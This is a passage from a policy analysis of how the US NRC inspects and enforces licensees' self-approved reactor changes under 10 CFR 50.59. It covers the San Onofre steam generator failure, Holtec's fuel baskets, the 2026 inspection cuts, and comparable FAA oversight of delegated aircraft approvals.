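The best test of how much it helps to let inspectors choose which sites to inspect comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which has strict emission limits and too few inspectors to enforce them everywhere. The researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants in three districts to extra inspections and left the other 479 for comparison, according to a summary, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, by J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials. Each treated plant was guaranteed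 an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. The regulator's own teams, each with an engineer and a scientist, carried out the visits but could not choose which plants got the extra ones.

The treatment more than doubled the number of inspections, but the plants' compliance improved only slightly. The random visits turned up fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. Duflo and colleagues then fitted a model of how the regulator picks plants to inspect. The regulator concentrated heavily on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. In simulations with the model, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate depends on the model, but the experiment directly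 measured the weak effect of the added random visits.

This supports the NRC's preference for choosing by risk, but Gujarat's regulator could move its visits from clean plants to dirty ones, while an NRC inspector must review a fixed minimum number of files at every site and chooses only which ones. Pollution also leaves outward signs, and an inspector can measure a suspect plant's emissions, whereas a wrong change determination may have no visible effect until an accident puts the equipment to use. Even in Gujarat, the researchers judged the regulator's information about pollution to be poor and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An NRC inspector choosing among short screening records probably has less information still.

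### Two paths for a violation

When an inspector concludes that a licensee violated 50.59, the NRC can use either of two methods to decide how serious the violation is. Staff call this arrangement the "dual path".

Under the Reactor Oversight Process, staff usually assess a problem at a reactor by its risk. They estimate how much it affected the plant's safety and give the finding a colour, as NRC (2025) describes in its current Enforcement Policy. Green means very low safety significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high. A violation that receives only a colour does not normally lead to a fine unless it had actual consequences, such as a release of radiation above the limits.

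Under the other path, traditional enforcement, the NRC assigns the violation one of four severity levels. It reserves this path mainly for violations that had actual consequences, were wilful, or may have hindered its oversight. Skipping a 50.59 analysis or a required approval counts as hindering oversight. Risk alone would be a poor measure of such a failure, because even a harmless change made without asking deprives the NRC of the opportunity to decide the matter in advance.

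| Severity level | General meaning | 50.59 example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Serious safety consequences, actual or possible | None listed |
| II | Significant consequences, actual or possible | None listed |
| III | Moderate consequences, actual or possible | Licensee failed to obtain a required approval, and the result rates white, yellow or red |
| IV | Less serious, but more than minor | 50.59 violation whose result rates green |

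The examples for Levels III and IV link the second path to the first. The same failure to ask for approval is a Level IV violation if the changed equipment turns out to matter little and a Level III violation if it matters more, so the level depends partly on luck. This fits the NRC's general policy of focusing its effort according to risk, but it weakens the reason for having a separate path, since the failure harms oversight equally in both cases. The NRC can still consider other circumstances, such as how senior the people involved were and whether the failure influenced one of its decisions.

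The same reasoning applies to an out-of-date safety analysis report, the weakness that came to light after Millstone. If a licensee judges a change against a report it failed to update, makes the change without approval, and the result rates white or worse, the NRC also treats the failure to update as an example of a Level III violation.

Violations less serious than Level IV are classed as minor. The licensee must correct them, but the NRC generally takes no enforcement action and leaves them out of its inspection reports. The NRC has followed some form of this practice since 1995, when it limited formal enforcement to Levels I to IV to concentrate on safety. If a licensee wilfully leaves a minor violation uncorrected, the NRC no longer treats it as minor.

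Under the general policy, a 50.59 violation is minor when its actual and potential effect on safety falls below Level IV. A screening record that omits one reason but reaches the right conclusion would presumably qualify. Cases are harder when the conclusion itself is doubtful. In 2016, NRC staff told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that the agency had not clearly communicated where the threshold for "more than minor" lay in 50.59 cases, or how to determine severity above it. Work to clarify the guidance was under way, but the office responsible for the 50.59 process was not taking part and did not know that inspectors were having trouble. An unclear threshold affects the statistics as well as the licensees, because one inspector may call a violation minor, so that it is not counted, while another records a similar one as a finding.

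### From a note in a report to an order

For most violations rated green or Level IV, the NRC issues a non-cited violation. The inspection report describes the problem, and the licensee does not have to reply. To qualify, a licensee with an adequate corrective action programme must enter the violation in it and return to compliance within a reasonable time. The violation must not be wilful, with narrow exceptions. On the traditional path, the NRC will also normally cite a repeat violation that its own inspectors noticed if the problem recurred because the licensee's last correction was inadequate.

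The NRC issues a cited violation as a formal notice. The licensee normally has to reply in writing with the reasons for the violation, the steps it has taken and will take, and the date by which it will comply fully.

The NRC considers a fine, which it calls a civil penalty, for violations at Levels I to III. For a Level III violation that was not wilful, it first asks whether the licensee has had another action at this level of seriousness in the past two years or the last two inspections, whichever is longer. If not, the outcome depends on the correction. A prompt and comprehensive one normally means no fine, and anything less means the base amount. For a repeat offender, a wilful violation or one at Level I or II, the NRC also asks who found the problem:

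| | Prompt and comprehensive correction | Inadequate correction |
|---|---|---|
| Licensee earns credit for finding the problem | No fine | Base fine |
| Licensee earns no such credit | Base fine | Twice the base fine |

The agency can depart from these results. It can also fine a licensee for each day that a violation of at least Level III continues, if the licensee knew of the violation and had a clear chance to stop it. To correct a 50.59 violation promptly, the licensee must quickly decide whether the equipment still works. It must then either properly evaluate the change, if it wants to keep it, or start restoring the plant to what the safety analysis report describes.

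The NRC's strongest measure is an order, which can modify, suspend or revoke a licence or require a firm to stop a practice. The NRC can make an order effective immediately if public safety requires it or the violation was wilful. It keeps fines below the level that would put a licensee out of business or impair its ability to operate safely, and uses orders when it wants an activity to stop.

### Whether low-level findings can deter

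In the standard account of deterrence, a firm weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the expected sanction, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the sanction. If a random sample of 18 is the only means of detection, a wrongly screened change at a two-reactor site has a 1 in 158 chance of being selected, so the sanction would have to be more than 158 times the gain to deter the violation. If a licensee saved a hypothetical $100,000 by not applying for an amendment, it would take a fine of almost $16 million, certain to be imposed on detection, to cancel that gain. At the same odds, the $2.1 million that the NRC proposed for the whole set of violations at Millstone would cancel a gain of about $13,000.

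Selecting changes by risk improves these odds. If the inspector draws the whole sample from 150 complex changes, each has a 12% chance of selection, and a sanction a little over eight times the gain would be enough. Employees, equipment failures and resident inspectors may also reveal a bad determination, and each of these raises the chance of detection.

Under the present policy, a green or Level IV violation normally brings no fine, and all 94 findings from 2013 to 2017 were at or below those grades. Even an unapproved change rated white normally brings no fine if it is the licensee's first such case in two years, the violation was not wilful, and the correction is good. Low-level findings therefore have no deterrent effect through payments to the NRC, however many files inspectors read.

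The NRC does impose severe sanctions. According to Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom*, a law firm's blog on nuclear regulation, the agency took 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, meaning actions at Level III or above, or with a colour above green. But those totals cover everyone the agency regulates, including users of radioactive material outside power plants, as well as individuals, and do not show how many, if any, concerned 50.59.

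Even a low-level finding creates work for a licensee. Its engineers have to redo the analysis, its managers have to answer for a public report, and if the change did need approval, the licensee must apply for it late or undo the work. Removing equipment already installed in a reactor could easily cost more than the original application. These consequences give a firm a reason to be careful, though it will weigh them less heavily because an inspector is unlikely to pick that file.

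The theory that violators weigh gain against sanction also fits some violations better than others. It fits a manager who knows that a change needs approval and tells staff to screen it out. The NRC treats such wilful violations far more severely. It typically considers them for Level III or higher, counts careless disregard of a requirement as wilful, and can act against the individuals responsible. The engineer who does not realise that the bearings matter has not weighed anything, and a larger fine would influence that engineer only indirectly, by leading the company to pay for better training or a second reviewer.

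The NRC's defenders can reply that low-level enforcement exists mainly to get mistakes corrected. The agency's policy aims both to deter violations and to encourage licensees to find and correct them promptly. These aims can conflict, because a licensee that expects a fine for every error has reason to look for fewer errors and write less down, and after-the-fact review depends on full records. When the NRC gives up the fine, the licensee logs the problem, fixes it and, if the system works, searches its own files. One finding could then lead the licensee to correct many determinations that no inspector would have read.

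This is a good argument for lenient treatment of honest mistakes, but it depends on how widely the licensee searches for similar errors after each finding. When the NRC decides on a fine, it considers whether the licensee applied its correction to all similar operations that could have the same fault. For a non-cited violation, the licensee need only restore compliance and address recurrence through its own programme. It can do that by correcting the one determination and reminding staff of the procedure, without reopening the several hundred other screenings that the same engineers completed.

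The findings data offer a rough test of whether corrections lasted. Inspections ran on a three-year cycle, so most sites visited in 2013 should have been visited again in 2016. Inspectors made 2.8 findings per 100 items in 2013 and 3.3 in 2016. The difference means little because there were only 22 findings in 2013 and 26 in 2016, and inspectors may have chosen harder files the second time. The figures do not rule out a benefit from corrective action, but they show no sign that licensees were making fewer mistakes.

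## How much the NRC reviews, from San Onofre in 2012 to 2026

A small sample usually misses the one file that matters, but in 2009 NRC inspectors at San Onofre, a nuclear station on the California coast, happened to pick the change determination for the plant's new steam generators. They spent two or three days on it and found nothing wrong. In January 2012 one of the generators leaked after eleven months of operation, and neither of the station's two working reactors ran again.

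### The replacement steam generators

A steam generator is a large heat exchanger. Hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them into steam, which drives the turbine. The tube walls are also one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material.

San Onofre's original steam generators were wearing out years before the reactors' licences were due to expire in 2022. The plant's owner, Southern California Edison, ordered four replacements from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in 2004, in a project it expected to cost about $680 million. In June 2006 Edison told the NRC that it would install them under 50.59. The new units had the same height and upper diameter as the old ones, but each was about 24 tons heavier and had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350. They also had a different tube alloy and redesigned bars to stop the tubes vibrating.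 Edison sought NRC approval only for the technical specifications it had to change, which covered tube inspection and repair and the peak pressure in the containment after an accident.

Edison's choice of 50.59 was normal, even for such a large component. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014), 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under 50.59 since 1989, and only 6 had done so after a licence amendment.

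Edison's screening found adverse effects and sent three changes in methods of calculation on to evaluation. Its engineers had calculated stresses with a computer program called ABAQUS instead of ANSYS, the program named in the safety analysis report. They had used a different published method to analyse how parts inside the reactor would respond to an earthquake. For the thinning of tube walls, they had replaced one program with manual calculations and combined several accident loads into a single limiting case. Edison marked the first seven of the rule's eight criteria "N/A". It answered "no" to the eighth, on methods, and concluded that it could go ahead without an amendment.

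### How inspectors read the file

Three inspectors visited San Onofre from 24 August to 4 September 2009 and reviewed 8 evaluations, 15 screenings and 12 plant modifications. The inspector assigned to the steam generators had joined the NRC straight from college, had been fully qualified for about 14 months, and was on roughly his second 50.59 inspection. One of his colleagues was still in training. Edison began installing the first reactor's new steam generators that September, so the inspectors had a rare chance to question a self-approved change before it was complete.

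The inspector later told the inspector general's investigators that his method was to search the safety analysis report for the words "steam generator", read each passage he found, and compare it with the licensee's list. He also remembered discussing with Edison's engineers their claim that ABAQUS and ANSYS gave results within 1 percent of each other. He did not recall looking at the report's section on mechanical systems and components, where the investigators counted at least 14 changes of method that Edison's screening had not listed. A senior NRC inspector who went through that section at the investigators' request thought Edison should have screened and evaluated at least 15 of the 41 computer codes named there. The 2009 inspector said he would issue a violation at once if he came across such an omission now and the licensee could not justify it.

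Two NRC branch chiefs with long experience of 50.59 also read the file for the investigators. Both thought the 2009 inspection should have caught at least some of the file's faults. Edison had made general claims without support, such as calling the new materials a "vast improvement", and had never discussed whether the NRC had approved ABAQUS for this use. One of the chiefs said he would have told Edison that its documentation was inadequate, and that Edison might still have had time to fix it before installation. Both also doubted that the ordinary inspection allowed enough hours to review such a document well. A separate NRC inspection covered the replacement work, but according to a former deputy head of the regional office, only about 60 of its 350 hours were for design, including the 50.59 review.

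Sampling calculations usually assume that an inspector who opens a faulty file will see the fault. At San Onofre, NRC inspectors selected the faulty file but missed the fault. A larger sample would not have helped, though a more experienced inspector or another week on the file might have.

### What a better reading could have changed

After operators shut down Unit 3 on 31 January 2012, inspectors found more than 100 tubes that had rubbed against neighbouring tubes. Eight tubes later failed pressure tests, so they could have failed in some accidents. Unit 2, already shut for refuelling, also had unexpected wear. Edison estimated that the leak gave a member of the public at most 0.00005 millirem of radiation, against an annual limit of 100. In June 2013, Edison announced that it would close both reactors permanently.

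Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, gave the NRC staff's account of what went wrong. Because of a design error, the flow of water and steam inside the generators was more severe than the designers had calculated and made the tubes vibrate into each other. Edison had not recognised the error, so its staff could not have considered it in the change determination. The three officials also argued that 50.59 is not a check on the design, which the licensee must first verify under a separate rule on design control.

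The NRC's enforcement followed the same reasoning. It cited Edison for failing to verify the design, and rated that violation white for Unit 3 and green for Unit 2. No fault in the 50.59 paperwork had made the tubes vibrate, and the NRC recorded only a minor violation of that rule, for justifying the switch to ABAQUS under the wrong part of it in the written evaluation.

It is still unclear whether the NRC's licensing reviewers would have caught the error if Edison had applied for an amendment. The region's former administrator, speaking with hindsight, thought they would at least have asked about it. Edison's design allowed a void fraction (the share of steam in the mixture around the tubes) of up to 95 percent, and no other plant was above 90 percent. He said a reviewer working through the agency's standard plan would have noticed the outlier, and he called the steam generators as designed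 "basically unlicensable", but he conceded that an amendment review does not validate a design.

### Whether Edison needed an amendment

The inspector general's investigators put this question to NRC officials and received several answers.

| Who | Answer |
|---|---|
| Former deputy administrator of the region | Yes, in hindsight; the NRC would not have approved the design |
| Leader of the NRC's 2012 special inspection, and the region's deputy administrator in 2014 | No, on what inspectors had reviewed, though a sample could have missed something |
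| Acting director of the headquarters reactor office | Could not tell, because of possible gaps in what Edison had screened and evaluated |
| Branch chief who reviewed the file | Could not tell from the documents |
| Dapas and colleagues, 2015 | Edison's conclusion that it needed none was consistent with the rule |

The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that there was "no assurance" the inspectors had been right in 2009 to accept that no amendment was necessary, though it did not rule that one had been. It also criticised how the 2012 team handled the matter. The rule lets a licensee switch to a new method without asking permission if the NRC has already approved that method "for the intended application". The team closed its question about Edison's methods because the NRC had approved them at other plants for "similar" applications, which is a looser test. The office said the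 team never documented an answer to the overall question.

Dapas and colleagues described the same inspections differently, writing that the 2012 team and its follow-up inspections had reviewed Edison's evaluations and determined that the conclusion met the requirements. They repeated the inspectors' judgement that there was no reasonable likelihood the switch to ABAQUS would ever have needed approval.

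But they did not examine the 14 changes of method missing from the screening. In August 2014 the acting director of the reactor office had told the investigators that the agency's records were insufficient to say whether Edison should have listed them. Some might properly have screened out, in which case 50.59 required no record of them. In the later review, the staff promised a notice reminding licensees to address every applicable change, but did not settle whether the 14 should have been listed. The review's finding therefore covers only the parts of the determination that inspectors had read. The inspector general's more cautious conclusion is better supported for the determination as a whole.

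The region's deputy administrator said finding out would take more inspection and questioned whether that would be a prudent use of resources for a closed plant. After an inspection in 2009, a special inspection in 2012, an inspector general's inquiry and a staff review, the NRC still could not show whether one of the largest self-approved changes in its history had needed its approval.

The staff review did not change the rule or the inspection hours. The staff promised workshops and training for inspectors, clearer guidance for headquarters staff, and two notices to licensees, one of them about a misleading sentence on methods in the industry manual that the NRC had endorsed. Many members of the public suspected that Edison had shaped the design to avoid an NRC review. The staff replied that there was nothing wrong with doing so, since a change that meets the criteria keeps the plant adequately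 safe. This is reasonable when the licensee has correctly determined that its change meets the criteria, but less reassuring when the NRC cannot tell whether it has. The former regional administrator would have gone further and exempted some design changes from 50.59 altogether. He thought a license amendment was worth the effort for any major component of the reactor's cooling system.

### The unread summary reports

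By 2014 hardly anyone at the NRC was reading licensees' 50.59 summary reports. Project managers at headquarters were supposed to review updates to the safety analysis report within 90 days and consider the 50.59 summaries at the same time. The inspector general's investigators checked the 21 most recent updates in two branches and found that project managers had reviewed 5 on time, 7 late but within a year, and 9 after more than a year. Only two of the reviews mentioned the 50.59 material.

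Edison sent six updates for San Onofre over ten years, as required, but NRC staff documented only two reviews, neither of which mentioned 50.59 changes. After the leak, inspectors noticed that Edison had made many changes to its steam generators over 25 years without recording them in the safety analysis report, the same weakness found at Millstone in the 1990s. Two NRC project managers told the investigators that the reviews were a low priority. Neither looked at the 50.59 summaries. One thought another headquarters group did, and the other thought the regional inspectors used them for something else.

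In March 2015, Dapas and colleagues promised to fix this. A working group would write comprehensive guidance for the reviews, and the staff would update the procedures and train people to follow them. But in August 2016, the NRC Office of the Inspector General reported that the Commission had approved a staff recommendation for headquarters to stop reviewing the summary reports in October 2016. The staff had made the recommendation during a drive to cut the agency's workload. Licensees still have to file the reports.

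The auditors also found confusion about what would happen when the existing reviews ended. Headquarters staff said that regional offices would take over, but regional staff had heard nothing official about it. Managers in the reactor office said that nobody would review the reports, because inspections would provide adequate oversight.

The managers had a point, given how little the reports contain. Project managers had mostly ignored the reports, so ending the reviews changed little in practice. But it also saved little time. The industry produced about 500 evaluations a year, so spending an hour on each entry would have taken 500 hours a year, a quarter of the time the NRC then planned to spend inspecting a single site with two reactors. In that time, someone at headquarters could have compared plants with each other and told inspectors which evaluations looked poorly supported. In Edison's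 case, a reader might have asked whether the NRC had approved ABAQUS for steam generators, a question Edison's evaluation never addressed.

The managers' reassurance about inspections was also soon outdated. Three months after the reviews ended, the NRC's revised inspection procedure took effect and cut the time on site from two weeks to one. The agency's newest engineering procedure, from 2026, has not brought the summaries back into use either. It suggests that inspectors ask the licensee for a list of its recent applicability reviews, screenings and evaluations, and it does not mention the reports already in the NRC's files. The list has the advantage of including changes that screened out, but it gives only titles and document numbers.

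### Training and guidance after San Onofre

Nearly everyone the inspector general's investigators interviewed in 2014 agreed that inspectors needed better preparation for 50.59 work. The leader of the 2009 inspection recalled a 2011 meeting that revealed that each NRC region interpreted the inspection procedure differently. The young inspector thought the NRC should define "more than a minimal increase" with a specific value.

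Inspectors received little training afterwards. The headquarters branch responsible for 50.59 asked for a one-hour introductory course and a 16-hour workshop, but in April 2016 management provided an online refresher of one to two hours. Four months later, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, staff still disagreed about whether inspectors would take it every year or only once. Inspectors with more than ten years' experience said they had received no formal 50.59 training since they first qualified. One region had organised its own seminar and invited inspectors from the others, but a staff member there said the region could not afford to do it again.

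Two internal reviews had also not reached the branch in charge of 50.59, which could have acted on them. One was a headquarters branch's draft study of the 50.59 process, which reportedly criticised the lack of effective training. The other was a self-assessment that Region I finished in September 2015, which recommended better guidance. When auditors told the staff responsible for 50.59 that inspectors found the industry manual hard to use, the staff replied that it was the best guidance on 50.59 in existence, though even the best guidance may be too hard for an inspector in his second year.

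The auditors recommended recurring training and a more structured way of managing the 50.59 process, and NRC management agreed to both. Neither step adds inspection hours, but San Onofre suggests that training inspectors can matter more than having them review more files.

### Holtec's fuel baskets

The parallel rule for spent-fuel storage, 10 CFR 72.48, lets a company approve its own changes to a certified cask design. Holtec International, a large American cask supplier, used it to change the basket, the metal grid that holds fuel assemblies in place inside a sealed canister. The new version had shims to fill the space around the basket, and Holtec bolted them to the basket's panels. Nuclear plants bought canisters with the new basket and loaded them with fuel.

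NRC inspectors later examined Holtec's determination and disagreed with it, mainly over how Holtec had analysed the basket's behaviour if a cask tipped over. The NRC concluded that Holtec should have applied to amend the cask's certificate, and in January 2024 it cited Holtec for three Level IV violations.

By then the fuel was already in the canisters. To reverse the change, a plant's owner would have had to return each canister to the fuel pool, cut open its welded lid and lift out the assemblies one at a time. This would have exposed workers to radiation and risked a handling accident, to fix a weakness that mattered only if a cask fell over. NRC staff judged that even if a basket failed in such a fall, the canister would stay sealed and the fuel could not start a chain reaction, so they left the loaded casks as they were. The agency then granted exemptions to plants that wanted to load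 more casks of the same design, and later adopted a policy of enforcement discretion for plant owners who had relied on a cask designer's faulty determination.

Each of these decisions is sensible on its own, but together they left Holtec's unapproved design in service, with three low-level violations as the main formal consequence. Once undoing a change is worse than living with it, the regulator can no longer refuse the change as it could have beforehand. It can still demand a better analysis or restrict future use, but it has a strong reason to hope that the new analysis comes out well, so a firm that understands this has less to fear if its error is found late.

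Replacing the steam generators at San Onofre would have been just as hard to reverse. Workers had to cut into the containment to remove the old ones and patch it afterwards. If the NRC had decided in 2011 that Edison should have asked first, it would hardly have ordered Edison to reinstall the old units. The September 2009 inspection was more useful than any later one because installation was only beginning. Dapas and colleagues drew a related lesson, describing work on inspection procedures to identify major modifications that technical experts might need to examine before the plant operates with them.

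### The inspection cuts of 2026

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC to make its inspections more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to remove unnecessary burdens from its oversight of reactors. The staff responded first by having inspectors, from July 2025, normally complete the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of aiming for the middle of the range. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King 2026), the agency's executive director for operations, its most senior staff official, then asked the Commission to approve a much larger revision. He estimated that the two changes together would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent, the largest change since the Reactor Oversight Process began in 2000. A typical site with two reactors would go from 2,012 hours a year before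 the changes to about 1,250.

The engineering part took effect on 1 July 2026. Under the NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026), two or three inspectors carry out an inspection lasting about two weeks every three years. This replaces larger team inspections every four years. The new inspection also absorbs the separate 50.59 inspection and reviews of valves, fire protection, ageing equipment and several other subjects. The NRC no longer specifies how many change determinations the inspectors must read.

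| Procedure in force from | Interval | Determinations to review at a two-reactor site | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2 years | At least 18 | 30 to 41 |
| 2008 | 3 years | 18 to 37, plus 5 to 15 plant modifications | 172 to 212 |
| 2017 | 3 years | 18 to 37 | 86 to 106 |
| July 2026 | 3 years | No fixed number | 175 to 210, for all engineering subjects |

The procedure includes five sample inspection plans of 175 hours each. Three include five hours for one 50.59 screening or evaluation, and the other two include none. Inspectors spent about five hours on each item in 2017, so each review would be about as deep as before, but they would review one item instead of at least 18. The NRC labels the task "low" in complexity. The inspector who reviewed the San Onofre file spent two or three days on it and still missed most of what was wrong with it.

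The plans are only examples, and a branch chief who worries about a licensee's determinations can ask for more. If the team reviewed only determinations, at five hours each, 175 to 210 hours would cover 35 to 42 of them, about as many as the top of the old range. Most of the plans also include at least one plant modification, at up to 35 hours, and an inspector who studies a modification closely will probably read the determination that goes with it. This is arguably a better review than a quick pass through many screenings, because the inspector learns how the equipment works. But it doesn't cover small changes like the pump bearings, which the licensee has already decided don't need attention.

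King also recommended eliminating the procedure under which resident inspectors examine plant modifications during the year and may find a bad determination. Parts of the procedure would move into the inspectors' checks of equipment and operators' performance, and into the new engineering inspection, which he said would look at risk-significant modifications sooner.

King also recommends raising the threshold between minor problems and findings and tying it more closely to risk. The staff have good evidence that inspectors applied the old threshold inconsistently. The number of low-level findings differed widely between the NRC's regions. The gap was largest in 2013 and narrowed after the agency trained inspectors in 2015. But the staff thought the questions inspectors use were still open to interpretation, and because the agency gave the training only once, its effect was fading as inspectors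 left. Licensees would still have to correct every problem that inspectors point out.

A higher threshold would, though, affect the findings that provide the evidence about 50.59. All 94 findings that inspectors made under the 50.59 and modifications procedure from 2013 to 2017 carried the lowest formal grade. If most findings of that kind become minor, a licensee will fix each mistake, but the public record will no longer show whether the licensee keeps making them. An NRC staff member objected to the new threshold through a formal non-concurrence, and the agency withheld the text of the objection from the public version of the paper.

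### The case for inspecting less

The staff's main argument is that plants have become safer while inspection has barely changed. King compared several measures over the life of the oversight process:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Precursor events (failures or degraded conditions that could have led towards a serious accident) | Down about 60 percent since 2000 |
| Unplanned shutdowns a year | Since 2020, about half the level of 2000 to 2004 |
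| Findings above green a year | About 70 percent lower in 2015 to 2024 than in 2000 to 2014 |
| Performance indicators above green a year | 86 percent lower over the same periods |
| Planned inspection hours a year | Down about 7 percent, from 2,165 to 2,012 |

Reactor closures explain little of this. Thirteen reactors shut down over the period and four started or restarted, but the staff got essentially the same results when they calculated the figures per operating reactor. The staff kept two features of the old system that they regarded as essential. At least two resident inspectors will stay at every operating plant, and inspectors will still cover every subject on the original list, though less often or in less depth.

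These are large improvements, and a regulator that never adjusted to them would waste effort. King acknowledged some of the weak points. Part of the fall in findings came from a change in how the agency scores security problems, unplanned shutdowns had risen slightly again in the most recent years, and the staff could not calculate how many inspection hours a given level of performance requires. The last point matters most because plants improved during 25 years in which the NRC inspected each site for about 2,000 hours a year, and nobody can tell from that record how they would have done with 1,250.

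The measures also provide little evidence of whether licensees correctly decide when to ask for approval, which is all that a 50.59 review examines. Precursor counts are good evidence that the equipment plants rely on every day has become more dependable, but a wrongly screened change to a standby pump causes no shutdown or precursor event until the pump is needed. At San Onofre, the indicators would have given no warning in 2010 or 2011 because the new tubes had not yet worn through.

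A better argument for cutting this inspection is its low yield. Inspectors spent nearly 20,000 hours on the 94 low-grade findings of 2013 to 2017, so staff looking for procedures with few significant findings per hour could fairly put this one near the top of their list. But inspectors also made no finding at San Onofre in 2009. A low yield may mean that the determinations were sound or that inspectors missed the faults in poor ones. To find out which, someone has to re-read a sample of files that inspectors have already passed. The two branch chiefs re-read one such file in 2014 and found a good deal wrong with it.

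### Risk calculations in the determination itself

The Commission's July 2026 proposal, which is not yet a final rule, would change what inspectors have to check in the files they do read. It would allow numerical risk results from a probabilistic risk assessment, a computer model of how a plant's equipment can fail and what would follow.

A numerical result could help with the old complaint about "more than a minimal increase", since it would give a licensee and an inspector a common figure to discuss. It could also show how several small changes to one system add up, which the summary reports have never done. But the number depends on assumptions throughout a large model, and an inspector with five hours for the item would have to take most of them on trust. At San Onofre, a risk estimate based on Edison's design figures would have been small because it would have included the assumption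 that the tubes would not vibrate destructively.

The other half of the proposal, which would let licensees with an acceptable validation programme change some methods without NRC review, is more relevant to San Onofre. All three matters that Edison evaluated for its steam generators were changes of method, as were the 14 that it left out of its screening. With such a programme, Edison might not have needed to show that the NRC had approved ABAQUS for the intended application or any other. The inspector would then have had to judge whether Edison's programme was good enough, which would have required a detailed knowledge of computer codes.

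## FAA oversight of approvals delegated to manufacturers, 2005 to 2026

The FAA already judges large aircraft manufacturers' programmes more than their individual results, much as the NRC would for changes of method under its 2026 proposal. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), FAA staff check how the manufacturer's own unit works and review a sample of the approvals it has issued. Much of the public evidence on this oversight comes from four audits that the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) published in 2011, 2015, 2021 and 2024.

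### What a manufacturer may approve

The FAA first let manufacturers certify some of their own work in 1956 and later added separate schemes for alterations and repairs. It merged them into the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) system in a 2005 rule, and every delegated organisation had moved to it by November 2009, according to DOT OIG's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015). About 80 organisations held an ODA in 2015.

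Under the rule (eCFR, *Organization Designation Authorization*, 2005), the company is the ODA holder, and the employees who act for the FAA are unit members, who together form its ODA unit. To obtain an ODA, a company must show that it has the staff, facilities and experience for the work and submit a procedures manual for the FAA's approval. The manual lists what the unit may approve, and the unit may do only what is listed. The manual also covers the procedures the unit must follow and how the company appoints, trains and audits unit members.

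Suppose a manufacturer redesigns a cargo door latch. Its engineers prepare drawings, stress calculations and test results to show that the latch meets the airworthiness rules. A unit member who specialises in structures reviews this material and, if it is sound, signs a finding of compliance on the FAA's behalf. After the factory builds an aircraft with the new latch, another unit member inspects the aircraft and issues its airworthiness certificate, the last step before delivery.

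The rule lets the FAA choose which of these findings to reserve for itself. No unit member may issue an approval until the FAA has made every finding it reserved. Industry representatives told DOT OIG's auditors that the FAA should be directly involved in critical projects with novel features. FAA officials also wanted to concentrate on work in which a company lacked experience.

| Decision | Who makes it | When the FAA sees it |
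|---|---|---|
| Finding that the FAA has reserved | FAA staff | Before the unit can issue the approval |
| Any other finding or approval listed in the manual | Unit members | Afterwards, if FAA staff select it |
| New function for the unit | FAA | Before the unit performs it |
| Change to the manual | FAA, except for changes that the manual leaves to the company | Before it takes effect, with the same exception |
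| Change in staff, facilities or structure that may affect the unit's ability to do a task | FAA | Before unit members perform that task again |

One aircraft manufacturer approved about 90 percent of the design decisions on its own aircraft, according to DOT OIG. Unit members can therefore decide most design questions before the FAA reviews them.

### Records of delegated approvals

An ODA unit must keep the data behind each approval and a record of the unit member's determination, whereas a reactor licensee that screens out a change may have only a short note. For design approvals, the company must keep this material for as long as it holds the ODA. It must also keep a list of every product the unit has approved, along with the names, qualifications and sample signatures of the members who did the work.

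The company may discard other records sooner. It must keep its audits of the unit and reports of problems in service for five years. It must keep records for only two years when an airworthiness certificate does not support a design project. This includes certificates for ordinary new aircraft off the production line, although those aircraft may fly for decades.

Under the rule, the FAA can demand any report it needs and inspect the company's records and premises at any time and for any reason, but the company does not have to file a regular summary report like the one the NRC receives every 24 months. The company must notify the FAA if it learns that an approved product may be unsafe or does not meet the airworthiness rules. It must also report within 48 hours any change that could affect its fitness to hold the ODA.

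These wide powers let the FAA, in principle, reconstruct any delegated approval and identify the person who signed it, but it has too few people to read more than a small part of the record. In 2015 it had about 700 engineers and 250 inspectors for more than 1,600 manufacturers, including the ODA holders.

### The 2011 and 2015 audits

An FAA team of engineers and inspectors, called an organization management team, oversees each ODA. A 2013 FAA order required each team to complete an 18-item checklist every year and a joint audit every two years. Boeing was the only company with a dedicated FAA office, which had about 40 staff. Members of other teams divided their time between several companies and other certification work.

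In June 2011, less than two years after the move to ODAs was complete, DOT OIG told the FAA that it needed to monitor unit members better and train its engineers, who were used to working on individual projects, to audit an organisation. By 2015 most team members had received training on enforcement under the new system, but FAA officials told the auditors that some staff still believed they could not impose penalties, and that disagreements between teams and their managers went unresolved.

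For the 2015 audit, DOT OIG chose five manufacturers at random from the 46 with ODAs and added an engine maker. The auditors interviewed unit members at all six companies and examined the work of the six FAA offices that oversaw them.

They found that the FAA could not tell how many people it needed. Its staffing model assumed the same average time for every ODA, whatever the company's size, and left out the Boeing office. At four of the six offices, team leaders were worried about staffing and a backlog of projects. One manager who asked for more people had to arrange to borrow staff from another office instead. The agreement took about six months to negotiate and covered only visits near the company's main site.

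The auditors also measured how much the teams looked at and how they chose it:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| FAA team members who did not complete the minimum number of inspections in fiscal year 2014 | 70 of 159 |
| Unit members at suppliers whose work the FAA reviewed that year | 16 of 411 |
| Unit members whose work one inspector reviewed, out of those he or she oversaw | 9 of nearly 400 |
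| Findings from two-yearly audits at five companies that were minor | About half of 123 |
| FAA offices that used data to plan inspections | 1 of 6 |

Unclear guidance partly caused the shortfall in the first line. Some teams thought they needed only one inspection for each technical specialty, while the FAA expected one from each person.

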